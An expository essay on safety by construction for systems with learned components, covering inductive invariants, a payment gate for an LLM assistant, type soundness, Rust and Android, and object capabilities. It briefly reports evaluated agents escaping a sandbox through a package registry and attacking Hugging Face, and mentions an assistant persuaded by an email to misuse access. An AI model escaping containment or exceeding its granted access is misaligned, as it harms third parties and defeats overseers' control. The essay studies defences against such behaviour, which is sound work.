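# Safety by construction for systems with learned components

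## Safety as a rule on transitions and safety as observed behaviour

Safety by construction means designing a system so that the rules for moving from one state to the next cannot lead into a forbidden state. It has drawn new interest because of systems with learned components, which are parts whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing as rules. Examples include a neural network that steers a drone and a large language model (LLM) that books flights or sends payments. Nobody can tell by inspecting such a component what it will do with a new input.

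One way to make a system with a learned component safe is to train and test the component until people trust it, an approach its critics call hope. The alternative is to put a gate, written in ordinary code, between the component and the world, and to prove properties of the gate. The component may then propose anything, but only the proposals that the gate admits take effect. The proof technique is about fifty years old and comes from work on programs that run several processes at once. Programming-language researchers use the same kind of argument to prove type soundness, which means that a program that passes the type checker never reaches a state the language leaves undefined.

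### States, steps and two kinds of property

A proof about every run of a system needs an exact definition of a run. Lecture notes from EPFL give the standard one. A transition system has a set of states S, a set of initial states I, a set of external signals A, and a transition relation r. The triple (s, a, s′) belongs to r when the signal a can take the system from state s to state s′ in one step. Each such step is a transition, and the admissible transitions are those the system's rules allow to take effect. A run, or trace, starts in an initial state and follows r at every step. A state is reachable if some trace ends in it.

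The description fits software agents well enough. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, models a state as a record of an agent's task, memory and history of tool calls, and each action as a transition. It treats the language model as a "non-deterministic oracle", a source of actions that need not follow any fixed rule.

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) distinguishes safety properties, which state that something will not happen, from liveness properties, which state that something must happen. For example, "two processes never write to the same file at once" is a safety property, and "the program eventually finishes" is a liveness property.

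Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property P as a set of executions. P is a safety property if every execution σ outside P has a finite opening stretch that already rules P out:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P

where σᵢ stands for the first i states of σ. A violation therefore happens at a definite step, and nothing that follows can undo it. Liveness works the other way round: every finite stretch has some continuation that satisfies P, so it is never too late for the good thing to happen. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property in this sense is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In *Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (1986) they tied each kind to its own method of proof. Liveness calls for a well-foundedness argument,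 which typically finds some quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Safety calls for an invariant.

An invariant is a condition that holds in every reachable state. Checking the reachable states one by one is rarely practical. Lamport noted in 1977 that processes running at their own pace produce so many possible orders of events that nobody can test them all. He checked two conditions instead:

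1. The initial state is legitimate.
2. From any legitimate state, every step leads to a legitimate state.

A condition that passes both checks is an inductive invariant, and by induction on the number of steps, it holds in every reachable state. The second check is stricter than it looks because it covers every state that satisfies the condition, including states the program can never reach, as Lamport (2024) points out in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*.

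A property can hold in every reachable state without being inductive. In an example from EPFL's notes, a counter starts at 0 and moves up or down by 2, staying where it is if the move would take it outside the range 0 to 6. "The counter is not 3" is true in every reachable state, because the counter is always even. But it is not inductive, because 5 satisfies it and a step down from 5 gives 3. The solution is to prove the stronger property "the counter is even", which is inductive and implies that the counter is not 3.

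### A payment assistant

The newsletter Computer Things gives "the account balance is never below zero" as an example of an invariant. Suppose a learned assistant proposes payments from an account that holds 100. The gate admits a payment if it does not exceed the balance, and the bank pays it later. The assistant proposes two payments of 60.

| Step | Balance | Pending |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | none |
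| The gate admits a request for 60 | 100 | 60 |
| The gate admits another request for 60 | 100 | 60 and 60 |
| The bank pays 60 | 40 | 60 |
| The bank pays 60 | −20 | none |

Both admissions obeyed the rule. "The balance is at least 0" is true at the start but fails the second check, because it still holds with 40 in the account and 60 pending, and the next payment makes the balance negative. That state is reachable, so the property is false as well as not inductive. A property can also fail the second check and still be true in every reachable state, as happened with the counter. CSCI 1710's course notes *Counterexamples To Induction* warn students that a failed induction step doesn't prove that a property is not an invariant.

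The rule fails because it checks the balance but not the pending payments. If b is the balance and p is the sum of the pending payments, the repaired condition is b ≥ p, and the matching gate admits a request for x only if x is positive and p + x ≤ b. *Formal Verification of Systems Software* (Howell and Kapritsos, 2022) sets out three obligations for a proof of this kind: the condition holds at the start, every step preserves it, and it implies the safety property. Because this system has two kinds of step, the proof needs four short checks.

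- **Start:** b is 100 and p is 0, so b ≥ p.
- **Admission:** b stays the same and p becomes p + x, which the gate has just compared with b.
- **Payment:** b and p both fall by x, so the difference between them does not change.
- **Safety:** p is a sum of positive amounts, so b ≥ p ≥ 0.

The second request for 60 now fails, since 60 + 60 is more than 100. But "the balance is at least 0" is still not inductive in the repaired system. A state with 10 in the account and 60 pending satisfies it, and paying the 60 leaves a balance of −50. The new gate prevents that state, but proving this requires the stronger condition.

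This proof does not refer to the assistant. Because x can be any positive amount, the balance stays at or above 0 whether the assistant is well trained, badly trained or under an attacker's control. A structural guarantee is a safety claim proved for all admissible transitions, with no assumption about how the learned component behaves.

Of the proof's other assumptions, the easiest to overlook is that amounts are positive. If the gate did not test for this, the assistant could request −50. The pending sum would drop to −50, leaving room for a request of 150, because −50 + 150 = 100. If the bank then paid the 150 first, the balance would be −50. The condition b ≥ p would hold throughout (both are −50 at the end), so the checks on admission and payment would still pass, and only the last check would fail.

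The gate must also read b and p and record the new request as one indivisible operation. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, gives an example of the failure this prevents. Two agents share a budget of 100,000. One may spend 45,000 and the other 60,000, and each sees only its own part of the state. If both spend at once, they exceed the budget by 5,000. Database researchers call this write skew. Sterling proposes a single component that sees the whole state and accepts or rejects every proposal, and he gives a theorem that the declared invariants hold under arbitrary proposals, including hostile ones. He reports that a language model wrote about 90 per cent of the appendix containing the proofs and that he caught errors in earlier versions, so the details call for some caution. The underlying argument is the one above, which a reader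 can check by hand.

### What tests and training can support

Behavioural evidence for a safety claim comes from observing or training the learned component. Suppose the owners of the first, faulty gate run 3,000 trial sessions with an assistant that happens to wait for each payment to clear before it proposes the next. No session ends below zero. If the sessions are independent and real use resembles them, standard statistics put the failure rate below about 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Then an update makes the assistant send requests in pairs. The gate still has the same fault, and the 3,000 sessions provide no evidence about the updated assistant.

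*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains the gap by the logical form of the claim. "This program is safe" means that no violation occurs for any input after any number of steps. Logicians call a statement of this form Π₁. One counterexample refutes it, but passing a finite number of tests does not prove it. An invariant proof can, because each part of the proof concerns one state or one step, so a finite proof covers runs of any length. A real machine has finite memory, so in principle one could check every state, but a machine with n bits of memory has up to 2ⁿ states, which is far too many to check.

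Kang and Kim conclude that a system with a clean test record and no proof is "a lucky guesser at best". They define assurance as all or nothing, so a claim without an available proof has none. That seems too harsh as a general verdict on testing, because a bound on the failure rate is useful wherever a rare failure is tolerable. The bound is much less useful against an adversary, who picks an input that fails instead of drawing inputs at random.

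Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, offer a finer ordering. Their main result is a proof that the software around a model enforces its policy for every action the model could choose. To place that result among other methods, they rank guarantees by the set of adversarial scenarios that each one covers:

Empirical ⊆ Distributional ⊆ Universal

| Guarantee | What it covers | Methods that Moon and Varshney place here |
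|---|---|---|
| Empirical | Inputs that someone has tested | Red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail), interpretability, monitoring of a model's written reasoning, ordinary sandboxes |
| Distributional | Inputs from a stated distribution | Training on human feedback, training on written principles |
| Universal | Every action the interface can express | Containment verification |

Moon and Varshney devised this classification, and their own method is the only one they rank as universal. They rank ordinary sandboxes as only empirical because engineers audit them but do not prove them correct; a sandbox with a proof would presumably rank higher. The nesting is also looser than the symbols suggest, because a passed test settles the matter for the input tested, whereas a bound on the failure rate does not settle it for any particular input. The ranking reflects only the range of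 scenarios covered. Moon and Varshney state that their universal guarantee does not extend to truthfulness or deception, which depend on what the model's output means. Training addresses those, though imperfectly. The ordering still captures the main difference between the 3,000 sessions and the four checks, which is that the checks cover any assistant, while the sessions cover only one that behaves as it did in the trial.

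### Checks at runtime, and gates that refuse everything

A structural guarantee can depend on a check that runs while the system operates. The difference between structural guarantees and behavioural evidence is therefore not the same as the difference between analysis before deployment and checks at runtime. The payment gate, for example, runs every time the assistant makes a request, and the guarantee depends on it. Only the proof about the gate is done before deployment.

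*Tether* (2026) describes a policy engine for agents that works this way. The engine enforces a written policy at runtime, and its verification mechanism tries to prove that the policy satisfies its invariants over action sequences of any length. A language model attempts the proof by induction on the sequence, and Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, accepts or rejects it. A learned component can safely write the proof because Lean rejects any proof with a gap, whoever wrote it. In a common design, a second language model instead judges each proposed action. That check also happens at runtime, but the evidence for it is behavioural because it comes from how well the judge has performed so far.

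Some designs rely on both a structural rule and observed behaviour. *Governed Individuation* (2026) makes learning safe through a rule that is "structural, not behavioural", under which the learned modules have no write access to the gate's code or to the record of what the agent may do. The learning agent's safety then depends on a fixed verifier that does not learn and on a small trusted base, meaning everything that must be correct but that the proof does not check. In the experiments, though, the verifier is a monitor that can wrongly admit an action, so the structural argument depends partly on the monitor's measured error rate.

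A runtime check supports a structural guarantee only if every effect on the outside world passes through it, a condition called complete mediation. If the assistant also holds a debit card for the account, the balance can go negative even though the four checks remain valid. Kang and Kim describe a case from July 2026 in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating in an isolated environment escaped through the package registry, a server that supplies software and was the only part of the environment with internet access. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but its monitor did not cover the path through the registry.

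Even a gate that nothing can bypass may be useless. Alpern and Schneider observe that a safety property can never require that something eventually happen, so a gate that refuses every request is safe, and the account holds 100 forever. The repaired gate has a milder version of this problem. If the bank never pays or cancels a pending 60, that money stays locked, and the gate keeps refusing requests that the account could cover. "The bank eventually pays every admitted request" is a liveness property and needs its own proof. If the bank pays in order of arrival, the number of requests ahead of any given one falls with each payment, and a whole number cannot fall below zero, so the request's turn must come. That argument assumes that the bank keeps paying, an assumption the safety proof did not need. Sterling leaves liveness to a later paper. Whether the assistant proposes the right bills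 depends on the learned component itself, and the evidence for that has to come from observing its behaviour.

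## What type soundness proves, and how far the analogy carries

The payment proof worked because every step preserved one condition, b ≥ p. A proof of type soundness has the same structure, but the steps are those of a running program. A type is a class of values, such as the numbers or the booleans (true and false). Before a program runs, the type checker works out the type of each part and rejects the program if the parts do not fit together, for example if a number appears where the language requires a boolean.

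Milner (1978), in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming*, summarized the result in the slogan that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". The theorem is narrower than the slogan. Milner gave every program a mathematical value as its meaning and reserved one value, "wrong", for failures at runtime. In the small language he studied, only two failures produce it: an "if" whose condition is not a boolean, and an attempt to apply something that is not a function. He then defined which values belong to which types, left "wrong" without any type, and proved that the value of a well-typed program always belongs to the program's type, so it cannot be "wrong". The theorem does not rule out programs that run forever, because their value is an undefined one that belongs to every type.

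All of this checking happens before the program runs. Milner pointed out that the compiled code therefore doesn't need labels recording the type of each piece of data, which makes it faster. Without those labels, no runtime check would detect a mistake in the type system.

### A proof for a language with numbers, booleans and "if"

Milner found his theorem harder to extend to languages in which a program can change what is in memory. Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*, introduced a method that handles such features easily. They treat running a program as rewriting its text one step at a time and prove that each rewrite preserves the program's type. Textbooks now present the proof as two theorems, progress and preservation, and a very small language is enough to show both.

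A term of the language is a number, `true`, `false`, or an expression `if c then a else b`, where c, a and b are terms themselves. Numbers, `true` and `false` are values, which means that they are finished and take no further steps. Three rules describe how other terms run:

1. `if true then a else b` → a
2. `if false then a else b` → b
3. If c → c′, then `if c then a else b` → `if c′ then a else b`

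The typing rules are just as short:

- Every number has type Num, and `true` and `false` have type Bool.
- If c has type Bool, and a and b both have the same type T, then `if c then a else b` has type T.

The term `if 5 then 1 else 2` is not a value, but no evaluation rule applies to it, because 5 is neither `true` nor `false` and cannot be evaluated further. Such a term is stuck, which is this language's counterpart of Milner's "wrong". In a real language without checks, the machine would still do something, but the language definition would not determine what. For example, C does not define what happens when a program writes past the end of an array, and attackers exploit such writes.

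**Progress.** If a term has a type, it is a value or it can take a step.

The proof goes by induction on the size of the term, and the only case that needs work is `if c then a else b`. Only one typing rule covers "if", so c must have type Bool. Since c is smaller than the whole term, the induction hypothesis says that c either takes a step or is a value. If c takes a step, so does the whole term, by evaluation rule 3. If c is a value, it must be `true` or `false`, because every other value is a number and has type Num. Then rule 1 or rule 2 applies.

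**Preservation.** If a term has type T and takes a step, the result also has type T.

If the term `if c then a else b` has type T, then by the typing rule c has type Bool and a and b both have type T. Rule 1 reduces the term to a and rule 2 reduces it to b, so either result has type T. Rule 3 replaces c with c′, which still has type Bool by the induction hypothesis, so the new "if" also has type T by the typing rule.

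Together the theorems discharge the three obligations of the payment proof. The type checker ensures that the program is well typed at the start, preservation keeps it well typed at every step, and progress shows that a well-typed term is never stuck. "The term is well typed" is therefore an inductive invariant. The safety property itself, "the term is not stuck", is not inductive. The term

`if (if true then 5 else false) then 1 else 2`

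is not stuck, but one step turns it into `if 5 then 1 else 2`, which is. Well-typedness is the stronger condition that closes the gap, as b ≥ p was for the account. The checker rejects this term at the outset, because the branches of the inner "if" have different types.

The stronger condition also excludes some harmless programs. `if true then 1 else false` runs to 1, but the checker rejects it for the same reason. Milner gave the practical example of a function that applies another function to two arguments. A programmer could use it to reverse a list of numbers and a list of words. That would work at runtime, but his system requires the two arguments to have the same type. He acknowledged that his system rejects some useful programs and was unsure how burdensome it would be to do without them.

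Despite its name, progress is a safety property, not a liveness property. It rules out only states in which a program has no result and can take no further step. Every program in the tiny language does finish, since each step makes the term shorter, but in a language with loops a well-typed program can take steps forever and never produce a result.

### Code that the type checker cannot approve

Programming languages in practical use usually let programmers bypass the type system. Rust, a language for low-level software such as operating systems, controls which parts of a program may change a given piece of memory. Its rules are too strict for some necessary data structures, in which several parts of a program share and change the same memory. Programmers write these structures in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler permits operations it cannot check, and put them in a library with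 an ordinary interface. Other programmers then use the library as if the compiler had checked all of its code.

Progress and preservation do not cover this arrangement, because both theorems apply only to terms that the typing rules accept. *RustBelt* (2017) instead used semantic soundness, an older approach that defines a type by how code behaves rather than by which rules accept it. In the tiny language, a term behaves as a Num if running it never gets stuck and any result is a number. By this definition, `if true then 1 else false` behaves as a Num, though no typing rule gives it that type.

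The typing rule for "if" remains correct when "has type" is replaced by "behaves as". Suppose c behaves as a Bool, and a and b behave as a T. Running `if c then a else b` starts by running c, which never gets stuck and can end only in `true` or `false`. Then a or b runs, and neither can get stuck or end in a value of the wrong type, so the whole term behaves as a T. A programmer who has checked by hand that an ill-typed fragment behaves as a T can therefore use it anywhere a term of type T is allowed, and the type checker can check the rest of the program.

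*RustBelt* applied this idea to Rust and produced the first machine-checked safety proof for a realistic subset of the language, using a somewhat simplified model. The proof extends to a library with unsafe code once someone has verified that library. *RustBelt* verified several important ones, including `Mutex`, which lets parallel tasks take turns with shared data, and `Cell`, which lets a program change data through a shared reference. An unverified library with unsafe code belongs to the trusted base, and an error in it can break the guarantee for the checked code around it.

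The technique also works for properties very different from Milner's two failures. In *TypeDis*, Moine, Balzer and colleagues (2026) designed a type system for disentanglement, a property of parallel programs that lets each task clean up its own memory without coordinating with the others. A program state is disentangled if no task holds a pointer to memory that a concurrent task allocated. They proved that every state a well-typed program can reach is disentangled, and checked the proof in Rocq, a proof checker similar to Lean. The type system forbids pointers from a parent task's memory to a child task's, although disentanglement allows them. Programmers who need such pointers can verify that part of the code by hand.

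Moine and colleagues also state which failures their theorem allows. A program may be finished, able to take another step, or stuck because it tried to read or write outside an array. The types do not rule out that last case, so the language checks array accesses at runtime, as OCaml and Haskell do. The meaning of "going wrong" therefore depends on which failures the designers of a type system decided to exclude.

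### Two type systems that were unsound

Researchers often prove soundness for a simplified model of a language, but programmers use the full language, whose features can interact in ways the model leaves out. *Java and Scala's Type Systems are Unsound* (Amin and Tate, 2016) presented short programs that both languages' type checkers accepted and that could turn a value of any type into any other type. They did so without a cast, an explicit instruction to the compiler to treat a value as having another type.

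The trick depends on null, a placeholder for "no object" that Java accepts in place of an object of any class. Some types can contain a real object only if one type is a subtype of another, as "integer" is of "number". The checker therefore treats a value of such a type as evidence that the subtype relation holds. But null is also a value of that type, even when the relation is false. The checker then validly infers from this false premise that a string can be used as an integer.

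When such a program runs, it usually stops with an error at the point where it tries to use the string as an integer. The Java Virtual Machine, which runs compiled Java code, records each object's class and checks it at runtime, so it does not rely on the part of the type system that failed. Amin and Tate therefore did not show that the virtual machine is unsound. If the compiled code had dropped its type labels, as Milner's approach allows, the machine could have read the string's bits as a number. Later versions of the Java compiler, or an additional checker for null, reject the original examples. The Java case is a good argument for keeping an independent runtime check even when a proof makes it look redundant.

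### Android's move to memory-safe languages

Android provides the best-known evidence of what happens when a large project moves new code to languages with stronger guarantees. Memory-safety vulnerabilities are flaws that let a program read or write memory it should not. Around 2019, the Android team began writing more new code in languages that rule out most of these flaws, mainly Java, Kotlin and Rust. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that they fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) gives the latest figure, which is below 20 per cent for the first time.

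The absolute number also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the share did not fall only because other kinds of vulnerability became more common. Google had projected 36 for 2024 after counting 27 by September. The number rose slightly in 2023, while the share continued to fall.

Vander Stoep also compared the languages directly. The team had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. Chance cannot explain the gap, because the upper limit of a standard 95 per cent interval for the Rust figure is about 1.1 per million lines, still some 900 times lower than the figure for C and C++.

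It is harder to tell how much of the gap comes from the type system. The C and C++ figure reflects many years of searching for bugs, whereas much of the Rust code is recent, and some of its flaws may not have been found yet. Google assumed in a simulation that a vulnerability survives for 2.5 years on average. Engineers also chose which components to write in Rust rather than assigning them at random. The decline in Android as a whole has further explanations. Google was hardening its C and C++ code during the same years, and vulnerabilities in old code become rarer as people find and fix them. Google estimates that five-year-old code has between 3.4 and 7.4 times fewer vulnerabilities per line than new code. The strategy relies partly on this ageing effect, because a project that stops adding unsafe code benefits from it without rewriting its existing code.

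The figures are more informative about escape hatches. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code, roughly 200,000 lines, is in unsafe blocks. If those lines were as faulty as C or C++, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities, but the team had found one. Vander Stoep does not claim to know why so few have been found, but he suggests that the blocks receive extra scrutiny, most of Rust's checks still apply inside them, and wrapping them in safe interfaces lets reviewers judge each block by itself.

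The one flaw was a buffer overflow in an image library, which the team fixed before any public release. As in the Java case, a second, independent mechanism protected against the error. Android's memory allocator surrounds large blocks of memory with guard pages that turn an overflow into a crash, so attackers could not have exploited the flaw even if it had been released.

Adding memory-safe code also doesn't fix the unsafe code that remains. The most severe flaw in Android's November 2026 update was a buffer overflow in a C++ file with a 2017 copyright notice, according to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026). BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026) describes a new Rust component in the phone's modem, whose software includes tens of megabytes of C and C++. If the older code shares memory with the Rust component, a bug in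 the older code can overwrite the component's data, even if Rust's type system is sound.

### From programs to learned proposers

The two theorems carry over to a learned component behind a gate.

| Running a well-typed program | Running a learned component behind a gate |
|---|---|
| The current term | The current state of the system |
| An evaluation step | An admissible transition |
| The term is well typed | The state satisfies the invariant |
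| Preservation | No admitted action leaves the safe states |
| Progress | Some admissible action always exists |

Let S be the set of safe states and A(s) the set of actions the gate admits in state s. Preservation requires that, for every s in S and every a in A(s), taking a in s can lead only to states in S. Progress requires that A(s) is nonempty for every s in S. Neither condition refers to the learned component.

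The repaired payment gate satisfies preservation but not progress. It refuses every request once the pending payments equal the balance, so after the bank has paid them all, the account is empty and no further action is possible. The designer can make the gate satisfy progress by adding "do nothing" to the admissible actions. Doing nothing is safe for a bank account, but the gate still can't approve any more payments.

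Progress is harder to satisfy for a physical system than for the tiny language, where nothing changes between evaluation steps. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a wall, it has not hit anything yet, but no available action will prevent the crash. Refusing every action does not help, because the car keeps moving. The safe states must therefore exclude every state from which the car cannot stop in time, and the gate has to intervene before the car enters one.

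The progress property also guarantees less for a learned component than for a program. The machine takes a program's next step whenever there is one, but a learned component may keep proposing actions that the gate rejects, even though an admissible one exists. The system then needs a fallback action that ordinary code can choose without the component.

### Where the analogy weakens

A type checker examines the whole program before any of it runs, so a rejected program has no effects to undo. A gate usually checks one proposal at a time. Suppose the assistant is booking a trip from the account of 100, and each flight costs 60. The gate admits the payment for the outbound flight and refuses the one for the return, so the balance never falls below zero, but the user has only half a trip. A checker given the complete plan could have rejected it before any money moved. Some designs regain this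 advantage by having the agent write an entire program for a type checker to inspect, for instance with Scala's capture checking, which tracks the resources that code can reach. Ordinary preservation proofs also assume that the code doesn't change while it runs, so proving that a running system can be updated safely requires a separate theorem.

A type checker does not check the model itself in any useful sense. The software that runs a neural network may be well typed, but its types establish only that numbers go in and numbers or text come out. They do not distinguish a request for 60 from a request for 6,000.

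The gate's guarantee has to hold even if the model is hostile, so the model may only send proposals to the gate. It must have less power than an unsafe block in Rust, which someone has to verify or trust because the guarantee is lost if the block is faulty. The two are similar in that both are code that the checker cannot approve, behind an interface that others rely on. A model that can run commands on the machine where the gate is installed is in the position of an unverified unsafe block, because it could change the gate. The gate, which is small enough for people to prove correct by hand, is the better counterpart of a verified Rust library.

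Soundness also does not mean that a program does what its user wanted. A billing program that should charge 60 to customers who have not paid, and 0 to those who have, is still well typed if the programmer swaps the two amounts. More than 80 per cent of the vulnerabilities in Android's 2025 figures were unrelated to memory safety, so a type system that guarantees only memory safety would not have prevented them.

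The payment gate has the same limit. If the assistant pays an electricity bill of 60 to the wrong company, b ≥ p still holds. A designer can build some of the user's wishes into the invariant, as Moine and colleagues built disentanglement into their types. For example, a list of approved payees would stop this mistake. But a gate can check only what the state records, so it will admit a payment to an approved company even if the user owes it nothing this month.

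## Capability safety: what code can reach with the references it holds

The payment gate protects the account only if the assistant has no other way to reach the account. Capability safety can ensure this. A capability is an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants the right to use it. In a capability-safe system, code can affect only what it can reach through capabilities it started with or legitimately obtained.

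Dennis and Van Horn described the idea in 1966, in a design for the core of an operating system. Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, explain it with two Unix commands that both copy a file. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the program `cp` receives two file names and has to open the files itself, so it needs the right to open all of the user's files, since the user might name any of them. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens the two files and passes the open connections to the program `cat`, which needs no other access.

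In practice `cat`, like almost every program, runs with all of the user's rights. In Miller and Shapiro's example, Solitaire needs only a window, the player's clicks and perhaps one file for a saved game, but it can also read the player's email and sell it without breaking any rule of the operating system.

### The confused deputy

Most operating systems protect files with access lists, which record who may use each file. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy tells a "nearly true story" about how this goes wrong. Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, had a compiler that collected usage statistics in a file called STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in STAT's directory, which also contained the company's billing records in a file called BILL.

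Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output, and one user gave it BILL, the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had the right to write to that file, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Every check worked as designed, but the compiler had rights from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not indicate which it was using. Hardy found no good repair. If the compiler refused all names in that directory, it would block legitimate requests. The rules for opening a file grew complicated, with fourteen "and"s and "or"s. A new system call let the compiler switch between its two sets of rights, but some programs needed more than two.

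In a capability system, the compiler holds a capability for STAT, and the user supplies another for the output file. A user who has no right to write to BILL has no capability for that file and so cannot supply one. Hardy worked for Key Logic, whose operating system KeyKOS was built on capabilities and included patented features. He therefore had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the argument is easy to check without relying on him.

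An assistant that reads strangers' emails while holding all of its owner's rights is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. Capabilities help the assistant less than they would have helped the compiler, which was ordinary code and would always have used the right capability for each job. A learned assistant that holds two capabilities may use the wrong one, particularly if the sender of an email persuades it to. The designer therefore has to limit which capabilities the assistant holds.

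### How references spread

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) sets out the object-capability model, which applies the idea inside a program, and presents E, a programming language that implements it. In this model, a program is a graph of objects, each consisting of code and references to other objects. An object can interact with others only by sending messages along its references, and a message can carry further references. In the graph below, an arrow means "holds a reference to".

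```
Owner ──→ Calendar
Owner ──→ Assistant ──→ Gate ──→ Account
          Assistant ──→ Notebook
```

An object can come to hold a reference in only four ways.

| Origin | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial conditions | The reference exists at the start | The assistant holds the gate |
| Creation | The creator of an object receives the only reference to it | The assistant creates a helper |
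| Endowment | A creator can give the new object references that the creator holds | The assistant gives the helper the notebook |
| Introduction | An object that holds references to two others can send one of them to the other | The owner sends the assistant the calendar |

These rules yield an inductive invariant. Let U be the assistant and everything it creates, directly or through its creations. Let B be the outside objects that the designer lets U use, here the gate and the notebook. The invariant is that every reference held inside U leads to an object in U or B.

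- At the start, the assistant's references lead to the gate and the notebook.
- An object that U creates belongs to U.
- Its endowment can include only references its creator holds, which already lead to U or B.
- A member of U that introduces two objects can likewise send only what it holds.
- An outside object can send U any reference that it holds itself, so the condition survives only if no outside object ever sends U a reference to something outside U and B.

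The first four checks hold for any code in U, because the language enforces the rules. Only the last check requires someone to read the code of the owner, the gate and the notebook. The gate passes if it answers requests with "admitted" or "refused" and never returns a reference to the account. If the owner sends the calendar, the check fails unless the designer adds the calendar to B and accepts what the assistant could do with it.

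When the condition holds, the assistant can change the account only through the gate, and the proof of b ≥ p covers every request the gate can receive. The graph has to include every route to the account, as complete mediation requires.

A weaker bound holds even if nobody has read any of the code. Every new reference either joins objects that were already connected, directly or through other objects, or joins a new object to its creator's part of the graph. Two unconnected parts of the graph can therefore never become connected. Miller and Shapiro summarize this as "only connectivity begets connectivity".

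Many popular languages are not capability-safe. C++ lets a program turn a number into a reference, so code can forge one. Java has global variables through which two objects can exchange references even if neither holds a reference to the other. The capability model also doesn't cover channels such as timing, and it doesn't restrict knowledge. Anyone who can work out a number or a piece of text has it. If a shop accepts card numbers as text, an assistant that finds one in an email and can message the shop can spend the money without a reference to the account.

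### Permission, authority and revocation

Miller and Shapiro distinguish permission, the right to use an object directly, from authority, which includes the effects a program can cause through other programs. Suppose Alice has permission to read the password file and Bob doesn't. If Alice sends Bob copies, he has authority to read the file. Similarly, the payment assistant has no permission to use the account, but it has authority to reduce the balance by whatever amount the gate allows.

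A programmer can limit what code can do with an object by giving it a wrapper instead of the object itself. This is called attenuation. The gate is one example, and Swasey, Garg and Dreyer (2017) give a simpler one in *Robust and Compositional Verification of Object Capability Patterns*. Untrusted code needs to read a memory cell that must always contain an even number. The programmer keeps the reference to the cell private and gives the code a function that only returns the cell's contents. This wrapper protects only the cell. If the cell contained a reference to another object, reading it would give the untrusted code full use of that object.

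Attenuation also answers an old objection to capabilities, that nobody can take back a reference once another program holds it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) lists this among three common misconceptions. Miller's dissertation describes a solution called the caretaker, which he credits to Redell. Alice gives Bob a reference to a forwarding object rather than to Carol, and the object passes his messages to Carol until Alice switches it off. Bob still holds his reference afterwards, but it no longer leads to Carol. He also keeps any information he has already copied.

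According to Miller and Shapiro, earlier researchers "proved" revocation impossible because they looked only at who held which permission and assumed that every program was hostile. On that assumption, the forwarding object might pass on messages forever. Anyone who reads its code can see that it stops once access is revoked. The guarantee is still structural, even though it relies on how a program behaves, because the program is a few lines of ordinary code that people can verify.

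Later work turned the graph argument into theorems about real languages. In *Object Capabilities and Isolation of Untrusted Web Applications*, Maffeis, Mitchell and Taly (2010) formally defined capability safety and proved that it implies authority safety, a more general property that is enough to isolate web applications from one another. They also proved that a subset of JavaScript based on Google's Caja project is capability safe.

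*Reasoning about Object Capabilities with Logical Relations and Effect Parametricity* (Devriese, Birkedal and Piessens, 2016) argues that earlier definitions, which bound the memory that code can reach, are too weak for verifying typical uses of capabilities. It defines capability safety by how code behaves, much as *RustBelt* does for types. Roughly, if every capability that a piece of code receives preserves an invariant, running the code preserves it too, whatever the code does. The paper's results also imply the earlier bounds on memory.

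### Invariants that survive arbitrary code

A program is robustly safe if its invariants hold even when it runs together with arbitrary untrusted code. *Robust Safety for Move* (Patrignani and Blackshear, 2021) studies this property for Move, a language for programs that manage assets on a blockchain. Robust safety matters on a blockchain because anyone can publish new code that calls an existing program.

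Their example is a module that defines a currency. Its invariant is that the values of all coins add up to the recorded total supply. The function that mints a coin first increases the total and then creates the coin. The invariant is false between those two operations, but this does no harm because no outside code runs then. Another function, `value_mut`, takes a coin and returns a reference that lets the caller change the coin's value. It changes nothing itself, so it passes a check that looks at the module alone. But an attacker can call it and add 1,000 to a coin, which breaks the invariant even though all of the code is well typed.

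Robust safety excludes the attack by quantifying over attackers. If T is the trusted code and ι its invariant, the definition is roughly:

for every well-typed attacker A, ι holds whenever control passes between T and A in a run of T + A

Patrignani and Blackshear split the proof between two tools. A state is strong if the invariant ι holds and the attacker has no access to the data that ι protects. The prover must show that trusted code that starts in a strong state restores ι before it hands over control. The encapsulator must show that the attacker still has no access to the protected data at that point. The attacker therefore cannot change that data, so the next call into the trusted code also starts in a strong state, and the argument repeats for a run of any length.

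Their encapsulator follows references to protected data through each function and raises an alarm if one could be returned to the caller. In a run on 310 modules with 2,717 functions, it flagged three functions, and on inspection all three were false alarms. The whole analysis took 62 milliseconds, compared with about 35 seconds for the prover.

The low rate of false alarms makes the tool practical. But the modules contained no real leaks, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the tool catches them, and we have to rely on the proof for that. Some modules also had no written invariants, and robust safety covers only properties that someone has written down. Patrignani and Blackshear believe that the existing Move Prover meets their theorem's requirements, but they left proving this to future work. The theorem covers integrity but not secrecy, because data on a public blockchain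 is visible to everyone.

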